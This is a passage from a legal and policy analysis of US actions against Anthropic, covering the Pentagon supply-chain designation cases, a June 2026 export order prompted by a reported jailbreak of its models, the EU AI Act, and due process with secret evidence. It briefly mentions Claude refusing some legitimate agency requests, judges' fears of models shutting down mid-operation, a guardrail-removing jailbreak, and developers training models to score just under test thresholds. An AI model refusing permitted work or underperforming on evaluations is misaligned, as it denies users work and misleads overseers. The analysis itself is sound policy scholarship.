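She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He stated that milder measures were unavailable, but nothing showed that anyone had considered them. The department could simply have stopped buying Claude. The department's own regulation required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, had supplied it.

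Officials' behaviour made their fear look less genuine. Before the designation, Hegseth had suggested he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", Michael emailed its chief executive to say they were "very close" to a deal.

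Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful and that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the government should have let the company respond first. She accepted that courts owe officials deference on national security, but held that even "maximum deference" could not justify upholding a finding with no articulable basis.

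Her ruling also covered President Trump's February order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Nobody defended the breadth of that ban in court. Government lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The government could still end its own contracts with Anthropic in the ordinary way.

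### The D.C. Circuit's opposite result

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

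The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference. The 2010 law requires an adversary, but the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that these words describe hostile acts. The majority disagreed and gave "manipulate" and "deny" broad dictionary meanings that require no bad motive. It focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had joined a brief supporting Anthropic and is a critic of the ruling.

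The evidence also looks much stronger under this reading. The department's stated reasons again came largely from an under secretary's memorandum. The case for secret sabotage had failed in San Francisco, but Anthropic had said publicly that it would insist on limits to how the military used Claude. The same facts could therefore amply support a finding that Anthropic would insist on limits while giving almost no support to a finding of secret sabotage.

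Henderson thought Congress meant to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating its product. This is a serious objection, because a test that every such contractor fails is a poor way to identify dangerous suppliers.

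The majority's worry was more practical. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). An incident in Lin's record partly supports that fear. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using a general commercial model, not the one Anthropic built for national security users, and the company worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin also found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its contract terms on the department. A model that refuses certain tasks could still fail at a bad moment, but the department could discover that by testing it.

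The courts also differed over deference. The D.C. Circuit gave the department "more deference" because the case involved a national security assessment. In April, it had refused to suspend the designation during the case after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. That order appears in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

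The judges' remarks in May supported the same conclusion. Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, because every supplier's model is a black box. Unpredictability is a good reason to be careful with AI in general, but it does little to distinguish Anthropic from other suppliers.

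The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the majority in Washington attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) makes this distinction in its title.

### Classified evidence and further appeals

The laws also treat secret evidence differently. Under the 2018 law, a company has 60 days after notice of its exclusion to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). A related provision, 41 U.S.C. 1327, requires the judges to set aside a decision that lacks substantial support in the administrative record or in classified information the government submits to the court. The judges can therefore uphold an exclusion based on evidence the company has never seen. This still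 protects the company more than the export law does, because someone outside the executive branch reads the secret evidence.

The 2010 law instead bars court review when the government limits disclosure of its decision. Lawfare has suggested that this bar might protect only the choice to keep information secret, leaving the designation itself open to challenge. The government had filed its entire record publicly, so Lin did not have to deal with hidden evidence. Her ruling therefore doesn't show what a court would do if a similarly weak public record came with a classified annex.

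Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different meaning. The case was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

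Unless the full court changes the result, Anthropic's victory in San Francisco does not return Claude to the Pentagon's supply chain. The D.C. Circuit's decision could also affect other developers. Officials restricted a model in June because they thought its safeguards were too weak, and under the court's reading, an agency could also exclude a supplier for insisting on limits that the agency considers too strong.

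### The EU AI Act

Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that this fight "could not take this shape" in Europe. The AI Act would not stop a defence ministry from dropping a supplier, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. But for commercial models it sets out a series of steps that US export law lacks.

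Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The panel needs "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. It must give its reasons and describe the relevant facts. This is a low standard, but an alert does not restrict anyone.

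The Commission can then gather better evidence. Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information from the developer. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if those documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts for this work and request access to the model, including its source code. An evaluator could therefore repeat a jailbreak and run the same task on rival models.

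Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It also lets the Commission require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act doesn't make this second power depend on such an evaluation, even though it is harsher, and sets only the general condition that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, but the drafters could have made this clearer.

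The Act's definition of systemic risk supports the use of comparison tests. The risk has to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Anthropic reported that a small, cheap model could do what Amazon's exploit demonstration showed. If so, officials would struggle to call the result a systemic risk. They would have a better case if the technique gave access to Mythos's full abilities.

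Article 94 extends the procedural rights in EU product law to AI developers. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond beforehand. Under this rule, notice of the June order on 12 June would have given Anthropic until 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the restrictions. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

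A developer can challenge a decision in the EU courts. A developer that ignores a measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

Much of the evidence would remain confidential. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests, and to request only the data strictly necessary to assess the risk. A regulator can therefore check a claim that the public can't see. Article 90 doesn't require anyone to publish an alert, so the lack of a published alert doesn't prove that the panel has never sent one.

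The process is also largely untested. The duties for developers of new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers under Articles 90 to 94 began to apply a year later, so it could not have used them when Fable 5 came out in June 2026. The urgent procedure will probably be the hardest part to apply well, because officials who fear an imminent attack will want to act before an evaluation is complete, as their American counterparts did.

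## What records should officials keep, and who can see them?

Even when officials must act before finishing an evaluation, they usually have time to write down what they know and why they are acting. Notes made on the day are more reliable than later accounts because the officials writing them don't yet know which facts will prove awkward. In the United States, these notes can also determine the outcome of a lawsuit, because a court normally reviews an agency's decision on the administrative record, the documents the agency had before it when it decided.

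### Why later explanations don't count

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court set out the basic rule that a court can uphold an agency's order only for reasons the agency gave when it made the order. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a utility company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. It said that court decisions about managers' duties required this, but the justices disagreed. The Commission's lawyers also defended the order on the basis of the agency's expertise, and the Court would not uphold it on that ground because the Commission had not given that reason at the time.

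In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court reviewed Transportation Secretary John Volpe's approval of federal money for a motorway through a park in Memphis. The law allowed this only if no "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. Volpe had given hardly any reasons and written no findings, so his lawyers relied on sworn statements prepared for the lawsuit. The Court rejected these as after-the-fact justifications and sent the case back for a judge to examine the full record. It said the judge could question the officials themselves if the record didn't explain the decision.

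*DHS v. Regents* (2020) concerned the Department of Homeland Security's decision to end a programme that protected from deportation people who had been brought to the country as children. Nine months after the department announced the decision, a new secretary wrote a memorandum with further reasons. Five of the nine justices declined to consider those reasons because she had offered them as an explanation of the old decision, when she could have made a new decision on new grounds.

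An agency that loses in this way can often reach the same result with a better explanation. The Securities and Exchange Commission did so after *Chenery*, and the Supreme Court upheld its second decision in 1947. The rule still makes officials commit to a reason that other people can test.

Officials gave different reasons for the June order: foreign military intelligence in Lutnick's letter, an unrepaired jailbreak in Sacks's post, and Anthropic's "recklessness" in an unnamed official's remarks to Fox Business two days after the letter. Under *Chenery*, a court would consider only the grounds Commerce gave on 12 June. A court would probably never apply that rule here, because Congress exempted export controls from most judicial review. But the real reason still matters. Repairing the jailbreak, for example, would do nothing about foreign spies who had obtained access to Mythos.

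### Private contacts and undisclosed data

In the 1970s the federal appeals court in Washington ruled on private lobbying and undisclosed tests, both of which resemble parts of the June episode. *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977) concerned limits on the films and sports that pay television could show. Broadcasters and cable companies kept talking to the regulators in private after the public comment period had closed. The court asked for a list of these contacts and received one more than 60 pages long. The judges objected to a decision made on one record for the public and another for people "in the know". They held that officials should generally refuse such conversations once they have proposed a rule, and should put a summary in the public file if one takes place.

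*Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) concerned dust limits for new cement plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had based the limits on tests, but released the details of those tests only after adopting the limits, too late for manufacturers to comment. The court held that an agency should not base a rule on data that is, to a critical degree, "known only to the agency".

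The same court was more lenient about disclosing White House contacts in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981). President Carter had discussed pollution limits for new coal-fired power stations with EPA officials after the comment period. Judge Patricia Wald held that the EPA did not have to publish a summary of the meeting, because the public record alone supported the rule. But she suggested that due process might require disclosure when such a conversation directly concerns the outcome of a case about particular people's rights.

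All three cases were about general rules made after public comment. The June order applied to one company, under a law that requires no comment period, so none of the cases obliged Commerce to disclose Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy's call or the NSA's review. Wald's remark is the most relevant because one company's rights were at stake, but she was describing a possible exception and did not have to apply it.

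The older decisions have also lost some of their force. The appeals court narrowed *Home Box Office* within months, and in 1978 the Supreme Court told judges not to invent procedures that Congress had not required. Before he joined the Supreme Court, Brett Kavanaugh argued that *Portland Cement* had no basis in the statute. *Portland Cement* would still matter if an agency covered by the ordinary rules relied on a developer's secret tests to write general standards for AI models.

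### Phone calls, messages and sources

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions well enough to protect the rights of the people affected, whether or not anyone can sue over those decisions. Regulations under the Act specifically include important decisions and commitments made orally. An official who conducts government business on a private messaging account must copy the message to an official account or forward it there within 20 days.

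The Act doesn't require a transcript of every call. But Jassy spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the day before the order, and if that conversation helped shape the decision, the Treasury should have a note of it. Jassy's earlier call with White House officials may instead fall under the Presidential Records Act, which covers the president's close advisers. The public generally has to wait at least five years after a president leaves office to request these records.

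Officials can easily leave informal bargaining out of their records. In August, five senators asked how the administration records changes that it persuades a developer to make, especially when officials have hinted at export controls. Their letter mentioned the Federal Records Act (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). The question matters because there may be no written order if a developer changes a model after an informal phone call.

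Intelligence agencies have a stricter practice. Intelligence Community Directive 206, in its 2015 version, requires a finished analysis to cite its sources and describe anything that affects their credibility, such as their access, expertise, motives and possible bias. The analysis must also normally summarise the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence as a whole. An invented description for June might read: "The source is the chief executive of a company that invests in the developer. He did not perform the tests himself, and we have not spoken to the researchers who did."

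Two sentences like these would help an official decide how much weight to give the warning. The directive covers written intelligence analysis, so it would have applied to the NSA's review only if the agency issued the review as written analysis. The directive did not bind Jassy, Bessent or Lutnick.

### The House members' twelve questions

The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked for answers by 26 June. Commerce does not appear to have published a reply, although it may have answered privately. Kessler's July testimony is the nearest public substitute. The table compares the members' questions with everything that officials, Anthropic and reporters have since made public.

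| Question | Subject | Public answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type of order and legal authority | Mostly: Bloomberg published the letter |
| 2 | Interagency and public process | Partly: Kessler said the letter needed no interagency review |
| 3 | Facts behind the military-intelligence risk | None |
| 4 | Evaluations, and who took part | Partly: Kessler named CAISI and reporters named the NSA, but neither's findings are public |
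| 5 | Whether other models can do the same | Only Anthropic's own tests |
| 6 and 7 | First contact, earlier requests, chance to respond | Conflicting accounts |
| 8 to 10 | Criteria for lifting the order or granting a licence | None in advance; the final letter listed Anthropic's commitments |
| 11 | Who decides on restoring access | In practice Lutnick, with other agencies' views |
| 12 | Letters to other developers, and general rules | Partly: Kessler expected more rules, according to S&P Global |

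People can now work out most of the procedure, often from leaks, but they know almost nothing about the factual basis for the central finding that foreign military intelligence might use the models.

The questions from the Members of Congress make a good but incomplete checklist. A complete record would also state who raised the alarm and what that person stood to gain, how confident officials were, what evidence pointed the other way, and why each piece of evidence had to stay secret.

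### A one-page record for 12 June

The record below covers a decision that begins with a briefing. The entries for 12 June come from public accounts, and a cell is empty where the information is missing from those accounts.

| Entry | 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Decision and decision-maker | Worldwide licence requirement, in a letter from Lutnick; Trump reportedly authorised it |
| Who briefed whom, and when | Jassy spoke to White House officials and Bessent on 11 June, according to people familiar with Amazon |
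| The briefer's interests | Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies its computing and has its own AI models |
| Exact words of the claim | |
| What officials saw | Possibly a written report from Amazon |
| Who checked it, and the result | The NSA reportedly found that users could remove the guardrails |
| Test method and number of attempts | |
| Government's comparison with other models | |
| Contrary evidence | Anthropic said that other models had the same capability |
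| How officials weighed that evidence | |
| Confidence, and likelihood of misuse | |
| Alternatives tried | Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models or, in Sacks's account, repair the flaw |
| Why a narrower order would not do | |
| Review date | None; the order ran "until further notice" |
| Reason for each secret | The White House called details of the jailbreak classified; it gave no reasons for the rest |

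Six of the fifteen entries are blank, and several others rest on unnamed sources. Officials may have recorded the missing facts and kept them secret, or they may never have asked for them. Those are very different failings, and only someone with access to the files can tell which occurred.

Officials could have published most of the missing entries safely. An attacker would gain nothing from a confidence level, a statement that officials had not compared the model with others, or a sentence on why they rejected an order limited to new foreign accounts. The exact claim and the test method might need editing, but the number of attempts is usually harmless to publish.

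A record also makes contrary evidence harder to overlook. Anthropic had said that the jailbreak also affected models "on the market for months", in the summary given by Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. If so, officials needed either to explain why Fable 5 was different or to restrict the older models too. An official who has to record contrary evidence has to address such a point, at least briefly.

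One objection is that people will say less if their names go on file. Jassy might not have mentioned the finding on a call about another matter if he had expected a newspaper to publish his words. Officials can reduce that risk by keeping the name in a restricted version of the record and publishing only a description of the source, though everyone would have guessed who "a large investor in Anthropic with its own researchers" was.

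Officials can write a record to justify a choice they have already made. Something like this happened in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, where the supporting memorandum came after Hegseth's public order. Each entry should therefore include its date and author, and someone who did not make the decision should confirm which tests had taken place. In an emergency, the first version can be mostly blank. "Not checked" is a useful entry if it is true, and officials can add results later without deleting it.

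### CAISI's reports

The public has even less information when the government's own testers stop publishing. On 9 June, three days before the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented President Trump's new order on AI security. The Journal's report, relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials. CAISI was to keep testing and share its results inside the government.

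Kessler later cited CAISI as the source of the government's independent assessments. The administration was therefore asking Congress to rely on a body whose reports it had reportedly withheld from the public. Classification alone does not easily explain a blanket pause, because the Commerce Department had assigned CAISI to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that might threaten national security.

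The pause had critics in both parties. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Cairncross to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He pointed out that its reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He also accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and that adversaries might steal the technology, so he asked that CAISI and the NSA work together and did not ask for everything to be public.

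The pause was not complete. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited a joint assessment by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute that appeared on a government website in July. It found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, attempted offensive hacking despite its safeguards. But he complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship. Officials may allow reports on foreign models more readily than reports on American ones, but a single assessment isn't enough to show that this is a policy.

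By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but still had no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political officials could alter or mute the findings, while supporters think the centre might gain influence and money. Publishing the findings would help settle that argument, because readers could see whether the results changed.

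Some work still comes out through partners. In October the company Scale published a benchmark for chemistry risks that it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Other people can use the benchmark to run a test, but they can't learn from it what the government found when it ran its own.

### The unpublished testing framework

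Trump's June order also told officials to write a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to their most powerful models before release. An official told Axios on 3 August that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the administration did not publish the final version.

Outsiders have learned about the framework from people who attended briefings. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download. Officials from several agencies carry out the reviews, rather than a single regulator. A month later,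 sources told Axios it was still unclear how a developer should approach the government or who would examine its model.

Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval, and they can't prepare for a process they haven't seen. The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the process is really "voluntary", given Kessler's remark that companies now know about the department's "tools".

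A Semafor columnist gave one of the better arguments for keeping the framework private. He or she thought the real value of early access was that it gave the government a head start in attacking and defending computer systems, which the government would want to keep to itself. The tests also need some protection, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to pass them or to score just under the threshold. A spy who wanted an unreleased model could use a list of the partners with early access to choose targets.

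These arguments apply to test questions, thresholds and partners' names, but hardly to the programme's legal authority, its deadlines, or how a company can appeal. The same column noted that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, though it said the government had probably not yet worked out much of a method to keep secret.

### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. It sued four agencies on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says the group wants only unclassified rules, and quotes an unnamed official's remark about the framework: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

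The two sides agreed in September on a narrower request, but on 30 October the government withheld everything it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index, which covers 60 pages:

| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (another law forbids release), 5 (internal advice) |
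| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters naming "trusted partners" | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

The government needs only one valid exemption to withhold each record. It has a strong case for the draft order, because Exemption 5 protects legal advice and early drafts. It also has a reasonable case for the 28 messages, since the names came from companies' confidential customer lists. Protect Democracy could reply that the government's choice of partners isn't a company's business secret, and that officials could black out the names and release the rest.

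It is harder to predict whether the government can withhold the framework. Agencies generally can't use the privilege for internal deliberation to withhold a policy they have adopted, but the government also claims the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. Under Exemption 3, it cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects information about threats and defences that companies share with the government. Officials' own rules for reviewing models don't obviously fit that description.

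Exemption 1 is probably the government's best argument for withholding the framework. The letter warns of "grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with the August remark, but the official may have spoken imprecisely, or someone may have classified the document afterwards, and courts rarely treat an anonymous comment as a binding admission. The June order made the benchmarks for covered models classified but didn't say that the framework was, so a judge might ask why the government can't remove the sensitive passages and release the rest.

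A judge decides such disputes afresh, and the agency must justify withholding each record, according to a Colorado ruling published by U.S. Courts. Judges can also read the documents privately, though they usually give weight to an agency's predictions about national security. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by early November.

The government offered the draft order as the record of its legal authority for the framework, but the draft is more than two months older than the framework. If the search was thorough, the four agencies found no later document setting out the legal basis for the programme they are now running. The absence of such a document from the index may matter more than the secret material.

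Officials need to publish a basic record when they act, because even a successful FOIA request can come too late. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog reached an all-time high in the 2025 financial year, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. At that pace, someone who asked for the June record the day after the order would have received it on 1 December, five months after the order ended. Even the usual legal deadline of 20 working days would have fallen in mid-July, after the order had ended.

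### Congress and inspectors general

Congress can see secret information that the public can't. Committees can hold closed hearings and issue subpoenas, but ordinary members have much less power. The four House members could only ask Lutnick for answers and offer to hear them at a classified roundtable.

The export-control law gives some members of Congress a stronger right. Commerce must give the chair or senior minority member of an appropriate committee information it has obtained under that law if they ask for it. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, invoked a statutory power in July to demand information about exports of AI chips to China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). She probably used this provision. She or her Republican counterpart could also use it to request what Commerce obtained from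 companies about Fable 5, though it might not cover the NSA's review. A committee that receives confidential information this way normally can't pass it on unless the full committee decides that keeping it secret would be against the national interest.

Access to records depends on officials preserving them. In a November letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), members asked Commerce, the State Department and the White House to preserve their records on Nvidia's chips and to confirm by 17 November that they had issued instructions to do so. The letter followed reports that officials had known about a suspected Chinese intelligence operation against the company's chief executive. A similar request about the June order would take little effort. It would be most useful for the calls of 11 and 12 June, because notes and messages may be the only evidence of them.

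The law entitles inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, to their own agency's records, including classified ones, without relying on a committee's goodwill. They can also interview staff and publish a redacted report. Without publishing the jailbreak, the Commerce Department's inspector general could establish whether and when CAISI had evaluated Fable 5 before the order, and whether Lutnick had read the result.

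Inspectors general have uneven reach, however. The heads of the Treasury and the Defense Department can stop some inquiries on national security grounds, although Congress must then be told. Each inspector general mainly covers one department, but the June decision involved at least three. None covers the White House offices that took Jassy's call, asked for the NSA's check and reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. President Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the one at the Defense Department, so those who remain have reason to wonder whether they would be dismissed for investigating a decision he reportedly approved.

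## How can a company contest evidence it has not been shown?

An inspector general may eventually read the NSA's review of Fable 5, but a company that has lost its product wants to answer the evidence while officials can still change their minds. Courts in the United States, Britain and the European Union have dealt with undisclosed evidence for decades, mostly in cases about suspected terrorists, foreign investors and frozen bank accounts. Unlike most of the parties in those cases, a developer can usually check officials' claims about its model by running it.

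### The minimum that US courts require

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's liberty or property without "due process of law", meaning a fair procedure. In 1999 the Secretary of State designated an Iranian opposition group and its political arm, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, as a terrorist organisation without telling them first. The government argued that they had no constitutional rights because they had only an office in Washington's National Press Building and perhaps a small bank account in the country. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001).

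The judges required the Secretary to give notice of a planned designation, hand over the unclassified evidence, and let the group respond, at least in writing. Officials could withhold the classified evidence, and could delay the notice if they showed a particular need. The Secretary had pointed out that the law already made her consult two other departments and inform Congress, but the judges replied that this was no substitute for telling the people affected. But they left the designation in place while she gave the groups a chance to respond.

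The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014) applied the same rule to a business deal. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon in 2012. One was near a base where the US Navy trains drone pilots (Martin, *CFIUS*, 2015). The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, found a security threat, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had already met the committee and submitted evidence. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who would dissent in Anthropic's case twelve years later, held that this was not enough, because Ralls had never learned what worried the officials and so could not address their concerns.

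A trial judge then told the committee to disclose its unclassified findings, list anything it withheld under executive privilege, and reconsider after Ralls had replied. The President's order stayed in force. *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls* predicted that the unclassified material probably wouldn't tell Ralls enough to answer the real concern. The two sides settled in 2015 on undisclosed terms, according to Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History*, and the committee let Ralls sell its rights to an investor. The courts never gave Ralls the classified evidence or decided whether the wind farms were dangerous.

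Unclassified evidence can matter even when the classified evidence is stronger. In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (2010), the Iranian group went to court again after the State Department refused to take it off the list. The government argued that showing the group the unclassified evidence earlier would have made no difference, because the case rested mainly on classified evidence. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument and suggested that a good answer to the unclassified evidence might also have changed how the Secretary read the classified evidence.

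The group did not learn until the lawsuit that it was accused of training women for suicide attacks in the Iraqi city of Karbala. Another report in the file stated that its ultimate sources were unknown. The court told the Secretary to say which sources she believed and which part of the legal test each one supported. It also noted that none of its cases under that terrorism law had settled whether it would be fair to base a decision critically on secret evidence.

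Under these rules, Commerce would have had to identify the unclassified evidence behind the June order. Anthropic could then have checked whether it had read the right report. A court following the 2010 ruling might also have asked how that report supported Lutnick's finding about foreign military intelligence. Congress exempted export decisions from most judicial review, but this would not necessarily defeat such a claim. The judges in *Ralls* heard one even though the law barred review of the President's decision.

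The government's best reply is probably that Anthropic had lost no property, since the Supreme Court held in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. That argument is weaker as applied to the company's existing contracts with customers inside the United States.

### Summaries, cleared lawyers and judges

In 2004 the US Treasury froze the assets of the Oregon branch of Al Haramain, a Saudi-based Islamic charity, over alleged support for terrorism. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, Inc. v. US Department of Treasury* (2011, amended 2012), the Ninth Circuit let the Treasury rely on classified evidence. But it also held that the government must try to reduce the resulting unfairness (Willamette Law Online, *Al Haramain Islamic v. U.S. Dept of Treasury*, 2011). The government could do this by writing an unclassified summary or by showing the evidence to a lawyer with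 a security clearance.

The Treasury had done neither, and the court found a violation of due process. It upheld the designation anyway because it thought the failure had made no difference. One of the charity's directors, who was also on the Treasury's list, said he would have resigned if he had known that his presence was a reason for the charity's listing. The Treasury could have told him in a one-sentence summary. But his claim is hard to believe fully because he was still on the board two years after he found out.

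A company that sees only a summary of the evidence can answer the concern it names, but can't tell whether the summary is fair. A lawyer with a security clearance can challenge the evidence itself, but usually can't discuss it with uncleared engineers, and so might not notice, for example, that the testers had used an outdated version of the model. Anthropic was better placed than most companies. According to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, the government had granted Top Secret clearances for its facilities and personnel after 18 months of vetting. If those clearances were still valid in June, officials could have chosen to show the NSA's review to a cleared Anthropic engineer, though the clearance alone wouldn't have entitled the engineer to see it.

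Sometimes only the judge reads the evidence. The Ninth Circuit described an earlier case in which the government used a secret file against long-term residents it wanted to exclude from the country. The judge who read the file found only material about an organisation they belonged to, and nothing about what they had done themselves. A judge might similarly notice that a secret file on a jailbreak contained no comparison test, but would be much less likely to spot an error if doing so required specialist knowledge or facts missing from the file.

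Secrecy can hide an ordinary mistake, as in the case of Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian student on the US government's no-fly list. After a trial, the judge found that an FBI agent had put her on the list in 2004 by filling in a form incorrectly. DHS's *Defendants' Response to the Court's Order Requesting Briefing on Access* (2013) argued in that case that the state secrets privilege is "absolute" once an agency has properly invoked it and the court accepts the danger of disclosure. Neither side can then use the evidence, so the privilege would not always help the government defend a restriction. But a company that needed the evidence to prove its own claim could lose.

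### Special advocates and the duty to give a gist

British courts use special advocates, lawyers who represent people in hearings they may not attend. Sir Anthony Clarke, a senior judge, described their work in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others* (2009). The advocates see the secret evidence, test it and argue for more disclosure. But they take instructions from the client only before they see it, and normally need the court's permission for any contact afterwards.

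In *AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quoted another judge's account of what a special advocate can do. The advocate can usually question whether evidence is reliable or consistent and suggest innocent explanations, but without the client's help can't supply facts that contradict the secret case. A special advocate for an AI company might notice that two test reports disagreed, but not know that the developer had changed the model between the tests.

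*AF (No 3)* concerned control orders, which restricted where terrorism suspects could live and whom they could meet. The Lords held that a suspect must receive enough information to give the special advocate effective instructions (*Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*, The Times, 2009). They followed a European Court of Human Rights judgment that gave an example. If officials allege that someone attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, the person can offer an alibi without knowing who the informant was, but general assertions give the person nothing to answer. The European court found one man's hearing unfair for this reason, even though the British tribunal that read the secret file had "no doubt" about him.

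Officials who must give a gist of secret evidence may have to choose between disclosing more and dropping the case. *Control Orders* (Worthington, 2010) reproduces parliamentary evidence about a minister who would not say whether he would withdraw his allegations until the court had ruled on disclosure. The minister dropped the control order after the special advocate had worked through the evidence in the case.

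Companies have benefited from similar rules. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court struck down a Treasury order that had shut Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, out of Britain's financial markets. The Treasury had given the bank no chance to object beforehand and could not justify singling it out, because other banks posed much the same risk. The judges had read a secret judgment in the case but said it did not affect their decision. A developer whose model does no more than rival models could also argue that it had been unfairly singled out, without seeing the secret evidence.

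### The European cases

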